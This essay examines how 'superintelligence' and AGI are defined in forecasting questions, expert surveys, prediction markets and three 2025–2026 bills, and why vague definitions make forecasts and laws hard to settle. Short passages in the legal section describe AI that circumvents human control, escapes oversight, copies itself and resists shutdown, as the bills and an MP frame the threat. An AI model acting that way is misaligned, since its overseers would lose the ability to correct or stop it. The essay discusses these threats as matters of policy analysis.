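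Disputed weights would also make bets on superintelligence hard to settle. According to Keefe, Smith thinks people shouldn't place ordinary bets on vague claims, because nobody can settle such a bet in a borderline case. Smith also describes a bet that pays out in proportion to the claim's degree of truth. A $100 ticket on superintelligence would pay $50 if the best system reached only the weak cut-off. Keefe calls such bets unworkable, since the two sides could never agree on the outcome.

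### Eighty percent and ten percent

Suppose that Ann gives superintelligence an 80 percent chance by 2030 and Ben gives it 10 percent. They may both accept every probability in the forecaster's table and differ only in which cut-off they have in mind, the weak one for Ann and the strong one for Ben. They would then agree about every event that anyone could observe, so arguing about computer chips or research budgets would waste their time.

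People can also give the same probability and still disagree about AI. If Carla and David both say 54 percent, but Carla uses the weak cut-off for "superintelligence" and David uses the strong one, David expects much faster progress than Carla.

Scoring the forecasts makes the confusion worse. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent gets 0.25. Suppose the best system of 2030 has 650 wins, so it passes only the weak cut-off.

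| Forecast | Score if the judge counts the system as superintelligent | Score if the judge doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| The forecaster's 54% | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Ben's 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |

The 54 percent forecast was slightly better or slightly worse than a forecast of 50 percent, depending on how the judge reads "superintelligence". One of Ann and Ben will look like an excellent forecaster and the other like a terrible one, although they expected the same thing. If each had published a probability for every cut-off, the judge could have scored them without interpreting the word. Both would have scored 0.04 for the weak cut-off, 0.16 for the middle one and 0.01 for the strong one.

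## What must be fixed before a forecast about superintelligence can be scored?

Ann and Ben could have avoided their confusion by forecasting how many tasks the best AI system would win at. But a judge can count wins only if someone has written down what counts as a win. Decision analysts, who help companies and governments make choices under uncertainty, check for this with the clarity test. Ronald Howard, a founder of the field, imagined a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the future but adds no judgement of her own. A question passes the test if she can answer it without asking what it means.

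A clairvoyant who knows everything that will happen could answer "Will the gauge at Heathrow record more than 10 mm of rain tomorrow?", but to answer "Will it rain heavily tomorrow?" she would have to ask how much rain counts as heavy. "Will there be superintelligence by the end of 2030?" has the same problem. Even if she knows every test result and secret project of that year, and the best system beats specialists at 650 tasks out of 1,000, she can't tell whether that is enough.

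A question can fail the clarity test and still be easy to score. If no AI system in 2030 is better than Claude Fable 5.2, nearly everyone will agree that superintelligence hasn't arrived. But forecasters can't count on the outcome being that clear.

Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, observe that research on forecasting is effectively limited to well-defined events with numerical probabilities. The best-known example is the Good Judgment Project, for which the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues recruited 3,365 volunteers to answer sharply defined questions. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision making* gives the project's own estimate that its best forecasts were 35 to 72 percent more accurate than those of four rival teams. Researchers cannot measure how well the same people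 would do on questions that cannot be scored.

### Eight choices

Somebody who wants "superintelligence by 2030" to pass the clarity test has to settle at least eight things.

| To fix | One possible choice | The dispute it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000 listed intellectual tasks | Does comforting a child count? |
| Human comparison group | The best living specialist at each task, with the tools of 2026 | Do the humans get AI assistants? |
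| Margin | Blind judges prefer the AI's work 99 times out of 100, on at least 900 tasks | Is a narrow win enough? |
| Reliability | No more than one serious blunder in 1,000 attempts | Does a brilliant but erratic system count? |
| Cost | No more than the specialist's fee | Does a $10 million answer count? |
| Date | The system exists by 31 December 2030 | Must the company have released it? |
| Evidence | Test results published by 30 June 2031 | What about a secret system? |
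| Judge | A majority of three named people | Who decides if the results are unclear? |

Every entry in the middle column is arbitrary, and a different choice could change the answer. The list is also incomplete, since the question writer must decide whether one system has to do everything or several may share the work. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* likewise recommends that writers of any kind of question decide what event counts and name the document or announcement that would prove it.

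Parallel Forecast's *Open Problems*, part of a project to build a dictionary for forecasters, suggests treating some of these choices as adjustable settings. Its example is a definition from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which requires a computer system to outperform the median employee in 95 percent of occupations, after at most six months of training, at no more than 10,000 times the employee's cost. A forecaster could write this as HLMI(0.95, 6, 10000), where HLMI stands for "high-level machine intelligence", and then give a separate probability for HLMI(0.95, 6, 5), which lowers the cost limit to five times the employee's.

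The last number matters a great deal. If the median employee costs $60,000 a year, a system that costs 10,000 times as much would cost $600 million a year. It would be a major scientific achievement, but hardly any employer would buy it. Some employers might buy a system that costs five times as much as the employee, or $300,000 a year.

### Tasks or occupations

Small differences in wording can move a forecast by decades. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI journals and conferences, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked 1,714 of them about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked 774 about "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could be built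 to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both groups were to consider what was feasible rather than what employers would adopt, and to ignore jobs such as jury service in which being human is an advantage.

Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves.

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in the 2022 survey | 50% date in the 2016 survey |
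|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 | 2061 |
| Full automation of labor | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 | 2136 |

The two 50 percent dates from 2023 are 69 years apart. This is odd, because an occupation seems to consist of tasks. If machines can do every task, they can do every occupation, so full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence.

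Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made them more cautious. In the preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add that some respondents may have considered physical work only when they read "occupations", or may have ignored the instruction about adoption.

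The forecasts also depended on how the question was asked. Some respondents named the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50 percent chance of arriving, and their answers put it 17 years away. Others gave the probability that it would arrive by certain fixed years, and their answers put it 34 years away. Both groups had the same definition, so a sharper one wouldn't remove that difference.

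These forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. Respondents in 2023 thought AI would need 22 years to prove theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal. That forecast was clear enough for people to see that it was wrong when OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture three years later.

AI Impacts, which runs the survey, has since published a 2024 round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle describes advanced AI as "sooner than we thought". It has also published a reanalysis, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, which pools the answers about tasks and occupations and so gives journalists one date instead of two. But if respondents understood the questions differently, that date mixes separate events, as the forecaster's 54 percent did.

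### Metaculus and the Atari game

Metaculus, a website where people forecast and earn points for accuracy, has written much longer definitions. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested*, asked its users for a date, and about 1,700 had answered by late 2025. The original title promised more than "weakly general". In Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, the same kind of system counts as AGI if it can

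- reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges chat by text and try to tell the program from a person
- score at least 90 percent on a set of Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to
- do as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admissions test, from images of the pages
- explore all 24 rooms of the 1984 Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

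According to Metaculus, a typical college-educated person could easily do all four tasks. The system must also be "unified", so a chatbot combined with a separate, specialized game-playing program would not qualify. The system should be able to explain its answer to an SAT problem, for instance, or report on its progress during the game.

By 2026 people were disputing whether AI had already met most of these conditions. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) reports a March post by Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school. He cited a tally in which GPT-4.5 had passed a weak Turing test, GPT-3 had handled the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 had done the SAT, leaving only the Atari game.

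That tally includes three different models, but the criteria require one. This may be a technicality, since a newer model can usually do what its predecessors did. The Turing test is a more serious problem. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that it is the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only one with a judge who is trying to expose the machine. Metaculus's administrators have also interpreted it as requiring reasonably well-informed judges. A chatbot that fools casual users for five minutes might not fool such judges. The contest's records don't provide an answer, because no program won the silver prize before the contest ended.

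Metaculus has a second question about "general AI", with harder conditions. They include passing a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, and assembling a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions. Under the rules, which the play-money prediction market Manifold reproduces, the question can be settled by a demonstration, a "confident credible statement" by the developers, or a majority vote by the question's author and two experts he chooses. A company might therefore settle the question by announcing that it had met the conditions, without a public test.

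casens (2021), in *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, asked how long superintelligence would take to follow weakly general AI, so its answer depends on the first question's. To count as superintelligent, an AI must be able to do any task that humans could do in 2021 at least as well as the best humans in each field. This definition is looser than Bostrom's because it drops "greatly", but stricter because it requires every task instead of "virtually all domains".

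The forecast is for the time between weakly general AI and superintelligence, so a dispute about an old video game can change the answer. Suppose superintelligence arrives in January 2031. If somebody demonstrates the Atari game in October 2027, the gap is 39 months. If no company bothers to do so until January 2030, the gap is 12 months, and progress looks more than three times as fast.

All three questions were open in late October 2025, and the first was still open when Mollick posted in March 2026. In October, the forecasters' median date for weakly general AI was 17 October 2027, and their median for the gap between that and superintelligence was 32.8 months, which together put superintelligence in July 2030. But their median date for general AI, which had to be able to chat for two hours and build a model car, was June 2033. Superintelligence therefore seemed likely to arrive about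 three years before general AI.

Part of this may be an artefact, because medians don't simply add up and only 332 people forecast the gap, compared with about 1,800 for general AI. But the result resembles the puzzle about tasks and occupations. In both cases, people may have responded more to a name, such as "superintelligence", than to the conditions it stands for.

### Coders, experts and superintelligence

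The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published the scenario *AI 2027*, divides progress toward superintelligence into milestones. One of the first is the "automated coder". *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?"; Lee, 2026) describes this as AI that can do an AI company's coding in place of its human programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, expected it to arrive in 2028.

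Automated coders would fall well short of superintelligence, since they could be bad at everything except programming. The AI Futures Project uses a broader milestone in its yearly survey of forecasters. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* defines this milestone as AIs being better than humans at every cognitive task. The median forecast in the 2025 survey was 2030. The project calls the milestone HLMI, the same name Grace and colleagues use, but their HLMI also covers physical work and must be cheaper than human labour.

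For superintelligence itself, the project's forecasting model replaces "greatly exceeds" with a ratio. The machine's lead over the best human has to be twice the best human's lead over the median professional, on virtually all cognitive tasks:

$$s_{\text{AI}} - s_{\text{best}} \;\geq\; 2\,(s_{\text{best}} - s_{\text{median}})$$

Here $s$ is a score on some task. If the best chess player has an Elo rating of 2,850 and the median professional has 2,500, the machine needs 3,550, which would earn it about 98 percent of the points against the best player. This is a clever way to choose a margin because it adjusts to how widely people differ at each task. But it works only where the size of a difference in scores is meaningful. Nobody knows what it would mean for a eulogy to beat the best human eulogy by twice the gap between that one and an ordinary one. "Virtually all" is also as vague here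 as in Bostrom's definition.

The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI more completely. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it asked a panel of AI experts and successful forecasters about a commercially available system that could outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90 percent of their useful non-physical tasks, judged by the standards of 2025, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The panel also decides whether AGI has arrived, which requires more than half of its members to agree that it exists.

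| Milestone | Tasks | Humans to beat | Cost | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Coding at an AI company | Its programmers | Not fixed | None |
| HLMI, 2023 survey | Every task | Human workers | Cheaper than humans | None |
| HLMI, 2025 survey | Every cognitive task | "Humans" | Not fixed | None |
| AGI, expert panel | 90% of non-physical tasks in each occupation | 90th-percentile professionals of 2025 | At most 5 times human labour | Majority of the panel |
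| Weakly general AI | Four named tests | Set by pass marks | Not fixed | Author and two experts, if disputed |

An older survey shows how to specify some of the missing details. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports answers from 2019 about machines that could collectively do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. The tasks come from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations, so a reader can look up both the tasks and the wages, but the survey doesn't require anyone to test the machines.

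The median expert on the institute's panel gave AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, expected it in 2050. Headlines tend to leave out that condition. Together, the two figures imply only about a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050.

Lee contrasts this with the *State of AI Report* of October 2026, in which the investor Nathan Benaich made nine predictions for the next 12 months. The last is "AGI 2027", with no definition. Benaich marked two of his ten predictions from the previous year as right, five as partly right and three as wrong, and he requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them. But "AGI 2027" has no conditions to check. It looks 23 years more optimistic than the panel's median, and without a definition nobody can tell how much of that gap is a disagreement about AI.

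### Zelensky's suit

If definitions always leave something open, an obvious remedy is to name a judge. Polymarket, a site where people bet cryptocurrency on yes-or-no questions, had a judge for its 2025 question on whether Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit.

Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelenskyy had worn military-style clothes since the Russian invasion of 2022. On 22 May 2025, 404 Media recounts, Polymarket opened betting on "Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?" A month later he came to a NATO summit in a tailored jacket and a button-up shirt. Photographs showed everyone what he was wearing, but even a clairvoyant who knew every fact about the outfit would have needed a definition of "suit" to settle the bet.

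Polymarket's rules for a bet on whether Zelenskyy would wear a suit relied on a consensus of credible reporting. Protos' *Polymarket’s $58M Zelenskyy suit bet will be decided today* cites the BBC, the New York Post and Reuters as evidence that he did. But if bettors dispute an outcome on Polymarket, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA make the final decision by vote, and those with more tokens have more votes.

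Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* lists three votes:

| Dispute | Winning answer | Share of votes | Share for "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 June | No suit yet | 92.74% | 7.26% |
| 30 June | No suit yet | 93.76% | 6.00% |
| 4 July | No suit | 93.25% | 5.44% |

The market closed at "no" on 8 July, after $242 million of trading. According to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*, it had briefly stood at "yes" on 1 July, and people complained of manipulation then and again after the reversal. One bettor called the result "the biggest scam in Polymarket history" and accused large UMA holders of taking everyone's money.

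The voters could respectably argue that similar cases should be decided alike. The Defiant reports that in May, UMA had decided that a similar outfit, which Zelensky wore to meet the US vice president in Rome, wasn't a suit. UMA also told Craig, a journalist at DL News, that its voters have a strong incentive to follow Polymarket's rules for the long-run health of the system.

UMA rewards people who vote with the majority and penalises those who don't, so voters gain by guessing how others will vote. Ninety-three percent agreement may show that the voters knew about the May decision, rather than that the outfit clearly wasn't a suit. The voting rules also don't stop token holders from betting on the outcome.

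The judge did settle the bets, and the winners got paid. A judge can also rule on cases that no question writer thought of. But forecasters still don't know in advance how the judge will apply a vague word, so they end up forecasting the judge's decision. By late June, for example, a bettor could do better by studying UMA's earlier votes than by studying menswear.

The same happens with AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's 80 percent forecast is the chance that most of its panel will agree that AGI exists. The definition gives the panel considerable guidance, but its members in 2050 will presumably be different people with different ideas of what "economically useful" means.

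One Manifold market takes this approach to its limit. In it, a user proposed monthly polls on whether weak AGI had been achieved, without defining AGI, and later similar polls about superintelligence. He considered this more scientific than criteria that one person had made up. When the market opened, a third of respondents already believed that weak AGI had been achieved. A forecast of such a poll can be scored because the result is clear, but the poll measures how people use a word rather than what AI can do.

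Question writers could help forecasters by asking judges to rule on sample cases before forecasting begins. A panel could decide whether each of 20 invented AI systems counts as superintelligent, including some that are brilliant at mathematics but poor at negotiation. Those rulings would help forecasters predict later ones, much as case law helps people predict how a court will apply the word "reasonable". Polymarket's bettors had only one precedent, and many seem to have ignored it.

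### Yes, but nothing has changed

Even with precise criteria, a system might pass every test without bringing about anything that people cared about when they asked the question. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a user worries that a rigid model, unable to develop truly new abilities, could satisfy the conditions for general AI. Traders gave a 76 percent chance that the Metaculus question would resolve without what he would call AGI. The market was tiny and used play money, so the figure is weak evidence, but the worry is reasonable. One of the tests is assembling a model Ferrari, and a company could train a robot specifically to do that.

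A precise question can also resolve too late. If nobody tests an AI on *Montezuma's Revenge*, the question about weakly general AI may stay open while AI transforms industries. Definitions that require machines to beat people at every task have a similar fault, because machines could master the last task decades after all the important ones.

For this reason, some forecasters prefer an openly vague target. In a discussion of broad AI timelines, one compared AGI to a cloud, which looks distinct from far away but loses its edge as you approach. He wanted to forecast when AI would be capable of dramatic social effects, such as taking over from humanity, making half of all people permanently unemployable or doubling the rate of technological progress. He considered these the dates that mattered for planning a career or finishing work on AI safety.

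A critic replied that these effects could happen at very different times, and that each was itself vague. People might argue for years over whether AI could take over, or whether someone was permanently unemployable or just unemployed.

The forecaster accepted this, but knew of no precise definition that would serve the same purpose. He considered asking when AI could replace 99 percent of today's fully remote jobs, but the answer might depend on a few jobs that people reserve for humans because of legal responsibility or personal relationships. He would also still have to work out what that date implied for the deadline he cared about.

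His argument is good for someone making plans, but it gives other people no way to check how well he forecasts. A possible compromise is to ask many precise questions related to the vague one. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner recommend this in *Superforecasting* (2015), where they compare small questions to the dots in a pointillist painting.

AI Futures Project does something similar every year. In 2025 its forecasters were about right on benchmarks, underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. These differences would not have shown up in a single score for "AI progress".

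Small questions can also give quick feedback. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to forecast the length of software tasks AI could complete, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. When the survey began, the best AI could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80 percent success, and the median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, the testing group METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which suggested well before December that the forecast was too low.

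Asking dozens of questions is also getting cheaper. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that hiring a team of top forecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, while AI forecasters now do as well or better on traditional questions. But somebody still has to write the questions and judge the answers, and the article says that prediction markets constantly game their resolution criteria.

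Even a large set of sharp questions leaves a gap. Let $Y$ be a sharp event, such as AI being able to do 99 percent of remote jobs, and let $C$ be the large social change that people care about. Then

$$P(C) = P(C \mid Y)\,P(Y) + P(C \mid \neg Y)\,P(\neg Y)$$

Suppose a forecaster gives $Y$ a 60 percent chance, and gives $C$ a 70 percent chance if $Y$ happens and a 10 percent chance if it doesn't. Her probability for $C$ is then 0.42 + 0.04, or 46 percent. Once the date arrives, a judge can score her 60 percent. The 70 and 10 percent are harder to check, because someone would have to decide whether the social change $C$ had happened.

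People may disagree mainly about these harder numbers. Epoch AI, a research group, compared forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later, and found that both groups did about equally well on the survey's questions for 2025. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that such AI is decades away, could make similar forecasts about next year's benchmarks and still disagree about how AI systems with high scores will affect the world.

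## How do laws and bills define superintelligence?

Three bills from 2025 and 2026, two American and one British, define superintelligence in very different ways, though none has become law. Unlike a forecaster, a developer can't choose which definition a court will apply. Under a bill now before the US Congress, a developer who misjudges the definition could go to prison for 20 years.

The oldest, S. 2938, is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It was still in committee in March 2026, when Senator Marsha Blackburn became a cosponsor, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026).

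On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which comes from the campaign group ControlAI, in the UK House of Commons. The government won't back the bill but is exploring narrower measures, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). Bills of this kind seldom pass without government support.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the bill remains in committee and has little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress.

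### Three definitions

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill applies "artificial superintelligence" to AI that has all three of these traits, or that somebody could easily modify to have them:

- It can work autonomously and effectively for long stretches in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It can potentially change its own functions in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight", which poses substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity.

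"Long stretches", "most" and "easily" are vague. "Match or exceed" also sets a much lower standard than Bostrom's "greatly exceeds", since an AI that only equalled humans would meet it. The last trait is the hardest to rule out, because "potentially" and "could plausibly" together might cover any system that writes code.

This vagueness does little harm, because no penalty depends on the word. The bill uses it only in a provision for the Department of Energy to tell Congress how close AI is to superintelligence and to propose responses, which may include nationalization. Developers' duties depend on how much computation they use in training. Anyone who trains a system with more than $10^{26}$ operations must take part in a federal testing programme and hand over code, training data or the model itself on request. A developer who refuses faces a fine of at least $1 million a day. But the system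 doesn't have to pass any of the tests, so a developer could build a superintelligence, submit it for testing and release it without breaking this law.

The Sanders-Casar bill would ban superintelligence, and its sponsors tightened their definition of the term before introducing the bill. They first announced it on 3 September with a summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. They published the full bill on 23 September with a press release, which Orlando Advocate reproduces in *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

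| | Summary of 3 September | Release of 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with humans | "match or exceed" | "exceeds" |
| Breadth | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | "most domains" |
| Systems that are easy to modify | Included | Not mentioned |
| Alternative test | Able to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity | Able to destroy or disempower humanity |

The earlier wording could have covered products already on sale. Claude Fable 5.2 does at least as well as hired professionals on about two in five freelance projects, so a prosecutor could have argued that it already matches humans across a broad range of tasks.

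The definition in the release doesn't specify which humans a system must outperform in "most domains". It also uses "exceeds" without Bostrom's "greatly", so any lead would be enough. That model doesn't qualify if compared with professionals, but it might if compared with ordinary adults, so the choice of comparison group could decide whether the ban applies to something that millions of people use.

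The alternative test is about danger rather than intelligence. Ganglani, a software blogger, objects in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) to the "or" that connects the two tests, because a model that is good only at designing pathogens might qualify. He adds that people worried about safety will like this and company lawyers will hate it. The pathogen model is a borderline case, since a terrible epidemic might still not destroy or disempower humanity. The system must also be able to "plan and execute" such an outcome, according to the Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), and a narrow design tool couldn't do that.

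The British bill bans AI that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities, meaning the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The definition doesn't mention the AI's intelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* quotes the definition from the bill introduced in Parliament. The wording matches ControlAI's draft, except that "capabilities" has become "capability".

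This wording avoids the questions of which humans and which domains to use, but "serious damage" and "render ineffective" are still vague. The draft is also ambiguous about whether a system must be able to defeat all four authorities or only one. Adding "any" or "all" would resolve that ambiguity, while making "serious" precise would take more than a single word.

When Sobel argued for the bill in the Commons, he said superintelligence would improve itself, copy itself and resist attempts to shut it down, but a system could meet the bill's definition without doing any of these things. He had also proposed a "kill switch" amendment to another bill. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, it defines superintelligence as AI that can autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability. A system needn't be autonomous or threaten any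 other country to fall under the ban. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records a January 2026 answer in the House of Lords that described the definition of superintelligence as a matter of ongoing debate.

Because each bill defines its own term, Executive Order 14434, which renamed ordinary AI "Super Intelligence", wouldn't extend these bans to spam filters.

### A mathematician and a burglar

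Two hypothetical systems, Theorem and Crowbar, show how much the definitions differ. Theorem proves conjectures that mathematicians have failed to prove for decades, but it does acceptable work on only one freelance job in ten and can't break into computers. Crowbar can break into almost any network and could shut down a country's power grid and military communications. It can do nothing else, and a person chooses its targets. Training Theorem took $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, and training Crowbar took $10^{24}$.

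| | Theorem | Crowbar |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal definition | No | No |
| Hawley-Blumenthal duties | Yes | No |
| Sanders-Casar, 3 September | Borderline | Doubtful |
| Sanders-Casar, 23 September | No | Doubtful |
| British definition | No | Probably |

Theorem is a borderline case under the September 3 wording because mathematics alone contains thousands of different tasks, and a court would have to decide whether they amount to a "broad range". The phrase "most domains" clearly excludes Theorem.

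The Hawley-Blumenthal bill covers too little. It wouldn't require Crowbar's developer to submit the system for testing, because Crowbar needed so little computing power, yet it would require Theorem's developer to submit a fairly harmless one. The Sanders-Casar definition might miss Crowbar too, since blacking out a country isn't the same as disempowering humanity. The rest of the Sanders-Casar bill might still apply to Crowbar, because the sponsors want their new federal department to supervise the removal of abilities such as carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks.

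The British definition probably covers Crowbar, which nobody would call superintelligent in Bostrom's sense. That makes it too broad as an account of what the word means, but it makes sense as a way of protecting the country, because the police and the army would be just as helpless against Crowbar whatever else it could or couldn't do. However, the ban also applies to the Crown, so the British armed forces might be breaking the law if they built something like Crowbar to use against an enemy, since somebody could use it against Britain.

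The bills also differ over a superintelligence that people can control, such as a system that far outperforms the best specialists at everything but can't change itself and runs on a sealed computer with a reliable off switch. The Sanders-Casar bill would ban this system for its abilities alone. It wouldn't count as superintelligence under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, because it lacks the last trait in that bill's definition. Under the British definition, the answer depends on whether "can cause serious damage" includes the damage the system could do if somebody let it out.

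### How the British bill avoids its own definition

A prosecutor would have trouble proving that a system on a company's servers could defeat the British state, and by then it might be too late to prosecute anyone. ControlAI's draft therefore regulates several of what it calls precursors to superintelligence.

**Resources** are measurable inputs that developers need. The list initially includes only compute, meaning the capacity of chips designed mainly for AI. Suppliers that the government selects must record who gets their computing capacity, how much they get and, as far as the supplier knows, what for. The draft doesn't limit how much a developer may use.

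**Skills** are abilities that suggest a system is nearing superintelligence. The draft lists hacking, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. A system has a skill only if it can use the skill "independently", with no meaningful human direction. Crowbar probably counts as a superintelligence, but it lacks the hacking skill because a person chooses its targets.

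**Accelerants** are research goals that would make superintelligence much more likely. The list initially contains only automated AI research, in which AI systems design, train or test other AI systems with little human control. Intentionally working on this carries the same maximum penalty as building a superintelligence, which is life imprisonment for an individual. A company can stay outside the definition if a person approves the plans before each "material stage" of the research, but someone still has to decide what counts as one.

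The main offence also depends on these lists. It covers activities that facilitate superintelligence, including those designed to produce a "material" improvement in one of the listed skills. So a company that set out to make a model much better at hacking autonomously could be guilty even if nobody thought the model was close to superintelligence. The draft rules out good intentions as a defence, so this would be true even if the company meant to help banks find weaknesses in their own security.

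"Material" is as vague as "tall", and the draft defines it by expert judgment. An improvement is material if a person with relevant expertise, looking at the evidence reasonably available at the time, would consider it a meaningful increase in the system's capacity. Ministers may also set numerical thresholds, but a court must treat these as evidence rather than conclusive proof.

Suppose ministers set the threshold for a material improvement at 10 percentage points on a standard hacking test, and a company's new model scores 55 percent, up from 40 for its previous model. The prosecution can cite the threshold, but the company can call an expert to testify that the test had become too easy and that the new model is hardly more dangerous than the old one. If the court still finds the improvement material, it must presume a substantial risk of facilitating superintelligence. To convict the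 company of recklessness, it must also find that a reasonable developer with the same knowledge and resources wouldn't have gone ahead.

A fixed threshold would let a company train its model to score 49 percent and stop. Under the British draft, a court could still convict if experts thought the company had held the score down or that the model had improved in ways the test missed. The drawback is that a company can't tell from the score alone whether it has broken the law, since it could be guilty at 49 percent or innocent at 51 percent.

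If two experts disagree, the draft doesn't specify whose view counts. It also doesn't specify what to compare a new model with, which allows a sorites argument. A company could release ten models, each scoring two points higher than the last. An expert might find none of the ten improvements meaningful, although the final model scores 20 points higher than the one before the series. Ministers could prevent this by comparing every new model with one from a fixed date.

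The list of skills may also cover more ordinary business than it seems to. One skill, acquiring money, includes independently generating enough revenue to pay for services or infrastructure. An AI agent that finds and completes freelance work could soon earn enough to rent a server. Many AI companies are trying to sell better performance at ordinary freelance work, which might therefore be a material improvement in a precursor skill.

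Officials can act before a trial, which avoids the usual weakness of a legal standard, that courts apply it after the event. They can order a company to suspend an activity if they reasonably believe that it is likely to break the law and that continuing it would create a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. If a listed skill approaches a level that endangers national security, they can also issue a renewable emergency direction lasting up to six months, even if the company has done nothing illegal.

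### Fair notice

American courts can strike down a criminal law for being too vague. The Constitution forbids the government to take away anyone's liberty without due process of law, and the Supreme Court has long held that punishing people under a very vague law does this. Such a law doesn't give people fair notice of what it forbids, and it lets police, prosecutors and juries decide arbitrarily whom to punish.

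The Sanders-Casar bill's definition of superintelligence has some clear cases. It excludes a pocket calculator and would include a system that easily beat every specialist at everything. These cases are enough to give the word a meaning, but the Supreme Court held in *Johnson v. United States* (2015) that having some clear cases isn't enough to save a vague law.

In Johnson v. United States (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a federal definition of "violent felony" because it was too vague. Samuel Johnson had pleaded guilty to possessing a gun after a felony conviction, which carried at least 15 years in prison if he also had three convictions for violent felonies. The law defined these partly as crimes that involve "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another", and the government counted his earlier conviction for possessing a sawn-off shotgun. Justice Antonin Scalia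 wrote for the majority that the court had rejected vague laws before, even when they clearly covered some cases. It had struck down a ban on "unreasonable" prices in 1921 and a Cincinnati ordinance against groups that annoyed passers-by on the pavement in 1971. Charging $1,000 for a pound of sugar is plainly unreasonable, and spitting in somebody's face is plainly annoying.

Many statutes require a jury to decide whether the defendant created a "substantial risk", and Scalia saw no general problem with applying such words to what somebody actually did. He objected to making judges imagine a typical case of the crime, estimate how dangerous it was, and then decide whether that was dangerous enough. Nobody knew how to measure the risk or how much of it the law required.

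The Sanders-Casar bill is better than the law in Johnson in one way, because a jury would consider a real system and its test results. But there is no agreed way to combine those results or to choose which humans the system has to exceed, so two juries could see the same scores and reach opposite verdicts without either misunderstanding the law. This seems similar to the double uncertainty that Scalia objected to.

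Ganglani adds that the ban turns enforcement into a forecasting problem. The offence is developing a superintelligence, but a developer has to start training a system months before anybody can test the finished version.

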